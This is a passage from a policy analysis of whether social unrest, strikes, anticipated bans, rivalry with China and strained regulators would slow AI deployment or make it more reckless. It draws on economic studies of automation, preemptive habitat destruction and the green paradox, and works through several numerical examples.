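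The threat of a strike may be enough to make robots attractive. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, describes a company that has to buy machinery before it bargains with its workers. If they refuse to work, the company loses whatever part of that spending it can't recover. In his model, the wage is:

wage = workers' bargaining power × (value of output − recoverable cost of machinery)

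Suppose the output is worth 100, the machinery costs 60 and bargaining power is 0.5. If the company can recover the full 60, the wage is 20 and the company keeps 20. If it can recover only 30, the wage rises to 35 and the company keeps 5. A robot that doesn't bargain then looks like a better investment, even if it costs more than the old machinery.

Presidente found that countries with stronger unions and labor rights used more robots, especially in industries such as carmaking, where companies can't easily sell their specialized equipment. He warns that the link may not be causal. *Conflict or cooperation* found that, among 25 mostly rich countries, those with more cooperative labor institutions also used more robots, so employers may automate because workers have agreed to it rather than because employers fear strikes.

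Evidence that expensive labor causes automation is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent, so if 100 of 1,000 factories would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would. A strike that wins higher pay could have the same effect, even if the employer doesn't want to punish anyone.

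Claims clerks in the imaginary region have less power than car workers because a strike would leave little expensive machinery idle. But if they walk out while their employer is halfway through testing an AI system, managers facing a backlog of claims could recklessly switch it on early, and it might wrongly deny payments to thousands of people. None of these studies measured whether employers skip checks during strikes.

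OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* proposes a legal rule requiring American employers that automate strikers' jobs to explain how the strike raised their costs and why automation became more efficient. The rule might protect some jobs, but employers wouldn't have to show that the new systems were safe.

### Hurrying before a ban

People sometimes rush to do what they expect the government to forbid. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners can lose the right to cut their pines if red-cockaded woodpeckers live in them. At mid-1990s prices, protecting a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales. The woodpeckers nest in old pines, so an owner could avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before the birds arrived.

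Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. A 50-year-old stand had a 44 percent chance of being harvested with no bird colonies within 15 miles and a 51 percent chance with many. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years earlier on average. That average could reflect one in ten owners cutting at 40 years instead of 70 while the rest changed nothing. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near the birds were more likely to cut.

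A more sudden rush took place in the same state in 1999. After regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months.

Better rules may prevent such a rush. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), a later draft, found little early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the government had halved the acreage that owners had to protect for each colony and had begun promising no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing birds. The timing suggests that these changes helped, but doesn't prove it.

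Economists have debated a similar effect in climate policy. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, warned that a policy to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could lead their owners to extract them sooner. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with a climate bill that the US Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. When the bill's odds of passing rose on a prediction market, the price of oil for future delivery fell. From these price changes, Norman and Schlenker estimated that passing the bill would have raised global oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent.

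However, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019. Schneider (2023) accepts that producers react in advance but argues that researchers tend to overestimate how much this affects climate targets.

These findings can both be right, because a company with a full oil well can gain by selling quickly, while a company that hasn't drilled yet may decide not to drill. An AI company is in both positions. It has finished models it can release early and planned data centers it may not build if it expects a ban. The threat of a ban could therefore speed up the release of today's models and slow the development of later ones.

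Suppose releasing a system now is worth 80 to a company. Waiting a year for safety work would make the release worth 90, because the system would cause fewer accidents and attract more customers. If there is a chance p that the government bans new releases during that year, waiting is worth 90 × (1 − p). The company does better by releasing now if:

80 > 90 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/9

With a 5 percent chance of a ban, waiting is worth 85.5, so the company waits. If protesters raise that chance to 20 percent, waiting is worth only 72, and the company releases the system without the safety work, which makes the release more dangerous.

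This assumes that the ban would spare systems already in use. Other rules change the result:

| Expected rule | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Releasing now pays if the chance of the rule exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new releases only | 80 | 90 × (1 − p) | 11% |
| Ban that also shuts down existing systems after a year, by which time the company has earned 30 of the 80 | 30 + 50 × (1 − p) | 90 × (1 − p) | 25% |
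| Ban on new releases only, but the company expects to pay 20 for accidents that testing would have prevented | 60 | 90 × (1 − p) | 33% |
| Ban on untested systems only | At most 80 | 90 | Never |

Companies have the most reason to rush when they expect a broad ban that exempts systems they have already released. A rule that exempts well-tested systems gives them no such reason. But this reasoning counts only the company's own gains and losses, which leave out most of the harm to other people. A company that loses little from accidents may release a system too early even when nobody is proposing a ban.

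The forest and wetland cases show that people do rush, but there is hardly any direct evidence about AI. The lawsuit over the data center in Lordstown, Ohio, shows why filing plans early can be worthwhile, but it involves plans for a building, not the deployment of an untested model.

### Growth and rivalry

A government may also need growth from AI to fund payments that calm unrest. In the five-year example of white-collar losses, 6.4 million Americans lost a job or never got the one they had trained for. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $192 billion annually. If the government collects 20 percent of additional output in taxes, AI would have to raise annual output by $960 billion, or about 3 percent, to cover that.

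A finance minister who had promised this money would be reluctant to slow AI down. Displaced workers might be too, since their payments would depend on the same growth. But well-tested systems also produce tax revenue, so the need for money is mainly a reason to deploy AI quickly, rather than recklessly. It would lead to recklessness if politicians needed the money before the next election and safety work couldn't be finished by then. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

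Rivalry with China is a more common argument for speed. The think tank CNAS (2025) considers cooperation with China unlikely and wants the United States to achieve decisive technical superiority, guided by a vision of AI that advances democratic values. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consulting firm American Global Strategies expects the country that innovates and spreads its AI around the world fastest to win. People who hold this view see a slowdown at home as dangerous because it wouldn't stop the technology and could let an authoritarian government take the lead.

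An opinion article in The Washington Times in June 2026 applied this reasoning to the domestic backlash. It concedes some truth in people's fears about jobs and power bills, but argues that China gains from every hour Americans spend debating AI because the debate creates political pressure to slow investment.

McGuire thinks that the public won't tolerate near-zero federal regulation of AI for long, and that a drastic pause in AI development is just as unsustainable. He wants the government to test advanced models before release, support displaced workers and tax some of the gains from AI. He also wants to stop China from using American chips, cloud computing and models. He thinks a larger lead would let the United States regulate AI and share its benefits without handing the advantage to China.

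For example, a country that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on safety and still lead by six, while a country with a two-month lead that did the same would fall four months behind. McGuire's argument is therefore not a case for recklessness, and a government that adopted all of his proposals would probably make deployment safer.

But having a lead doesn't guarantee that a government will use it for safety. A government that considers its lead vital may never feel far enough ahead to give up six months of it for safety work. Its rival may also cut corners to catch up. And politicians could adopt the popular half of the plan, competing with China, while leaving out the tests and taxes that companies dislike.

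Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argue that the competition with China is five races rather than a single sprint. These include one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption and another that they call a race to the bottom. By this reasoning, a country that develops the best model but mishandles its job losses could still lose. *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, questions whether it makes sense to speak of a race at all.

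These sources show that the argument is popular among people who advise on American policy, but not that unrest makes governments more likely to act on it or that companies have skipped safety checks because of it. The White House accord of September 2026 is slight evidence that companies haven't, since they agreed to outside audits despite the rivalry, though only voluntarily.

### When oversight weakens

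A government in crisis may have little attention left for AI safety. McGuire predicts that the longer politicians put off serious rules, the more likely they are to pass hasty ones in reaction to a crisis. Those rules could be forceful yet fail to protect people from the main risks, and they could also badly damage American competitiveness.

Suppose an agency has 100 specialists and needs five of them for a year to examine one AI model, so it can examine 20 models a year. If a crisis takes away 30 specialists just as companies double their releases to 40 models a year, the agency can examine only 14 of them, or 35 percent. Most models would then be released unexamined, even though the law hasn't changed.

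Other kinds of crises have weakened oversight in this way. During the American government shutdown of 2018–19, which began with a dispute over a border wall, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended most routine inspections of domestic food factories. In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests that it had not reviewed. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorization.

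Haste doesn't always have this result. The agency authorized the first coronavirus vaccines in record time, but only after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Officials had the money, the experts and an established way to test vaccines. Regulators have no equally settled way to test an advanced AI model, so their decisions in an AI crisis might turn out more like those on the antibody tests. But neither a shutdown nor a pandemic is political unrest, so these cases show only what a distracted or hurried regulator can miss.

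Regulators also need the public's trust, and fear of losing work to AI may weaken it. People who don't believe a regulator when it calls a system safe may not believe it when it calls one dangerous, and companies could then resist the regulator more easily.

Unrest could make international agreements harder too. A foreign government has less reason to accept limits on AI if its partner could lose power within months to a successor who might cancel the deal. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, less than three months after riots in more than 100 American cities. The historian Jeremi Suri argues in *Power and Protest* (2003) that unrest at home helped push the leaders of rival powers toward cooperation in those years, because they all wanted stability. Governments that feared AI-related unrest might likewise agree to slow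 down together.

The evidence that unrest weakens oversight of AI is therefore thin, and some history suggests that unrest can strengthen it. But weak oversight would lead to recklessness more directly than surveillance or strikes would, because it removes the people who check how AI is deployed.

### Which effect is stronger

Unrest can slow AI deployment while making it more reckless. Suppose companies release 100 systems a year, 10 of them without adequate checks. If unrest cuts releases to 90 but raises the unchecked share from 10 to 15 percent, companies release an average of 13.5 unchecked systems a year (90 × 0.15). With 90 releases, any unchecked share above about 11.1 percent would mean more unchecked systems than before the unrest.

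In a rich democracy, voters, courts and town councils can block construction, so unrest is more likely to slow AI than to speed it up, though this doesn't necessarily make the systems safer. In an autocracy, people have fewer ways to obstruct a project, and the government can respond to unrest by buying surveillance systems. It might still slow the adoption of software that replaces workers if it thinks layoffs would cause more unrest, so police AI could spread faster than office AI.

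The combination of unrest and reckless deployment is probably worst in weak democracies. Their leaders can import surveillance technology, and their courts and regulators may not be able to stop them or check the systems. These countries are also the most likely to have severe unrest.

Mild unrest mostly slows deployment because politicians can satisfy peaceful protesters by refusing a permit or changing a law. If protesters turn violent, the government is more likely to treat them as a security problem, as Britain did with the Luddites. It then has more reason to buy surveillance systems and less time for safety rules.

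A strong foreign rival makes it riskier for a government to give in to protesters. An American president could accept a long pause with little risk if China were years behind. But if China were only two months behind, the president might try to override local bans, and companies could more easily get exemptions from testing. The rivalry matters less if both governments fear unrest enough to negotiate with each other.

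Unrest could also switch between speeding up and slowing down deployment several times during a transition. At first, few people expect a ban, so companies have little reason to rush. That reason is strongest when politicians are promising bans but haven't written the rules. Clear rules that exempt tested systems would remove it. Later, employers may depend so little on human workers that strikes no longer hurt them, and governments may depend on taxes from AI. Both would then find it easier to ignore protesters.

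| Condition | Unrest is more likely to slow AI | Unrest is more likely to speed up AI or make it more reckless | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Rich democracy with many local permits | Autocracy, or a weak democracy that imports surveillance technology | Good for Chinese police AI; otherwise mostly judgment |
| Severity of unrest | Peaceful, local and focused on a building | Violent or large enough to frighten the government | Moderate for protest as a brake; weak for the rest |
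| Foreign rivals | Far behind, or willing to negotiate | Close behind and unwilling to negotiate | Mostly argument |
| Stage of the transition | Early, while AI companies still need many permits and workers | While people expect a ban but don't know its terms, or after AI has replaced most of the workers who could strike | Good examples from land use; almost none from AI |

In December 2026, the United States is a rich democracy with mostly peaceful opposition and a strong foreign rival. Its politicians have promised pauses without settling the details, so a developer in Texas has good reason to seek permits before the new governor takes office in January. An AI company has no such deadline for releasing a model, because the promised moratorium covers data centers but not models.
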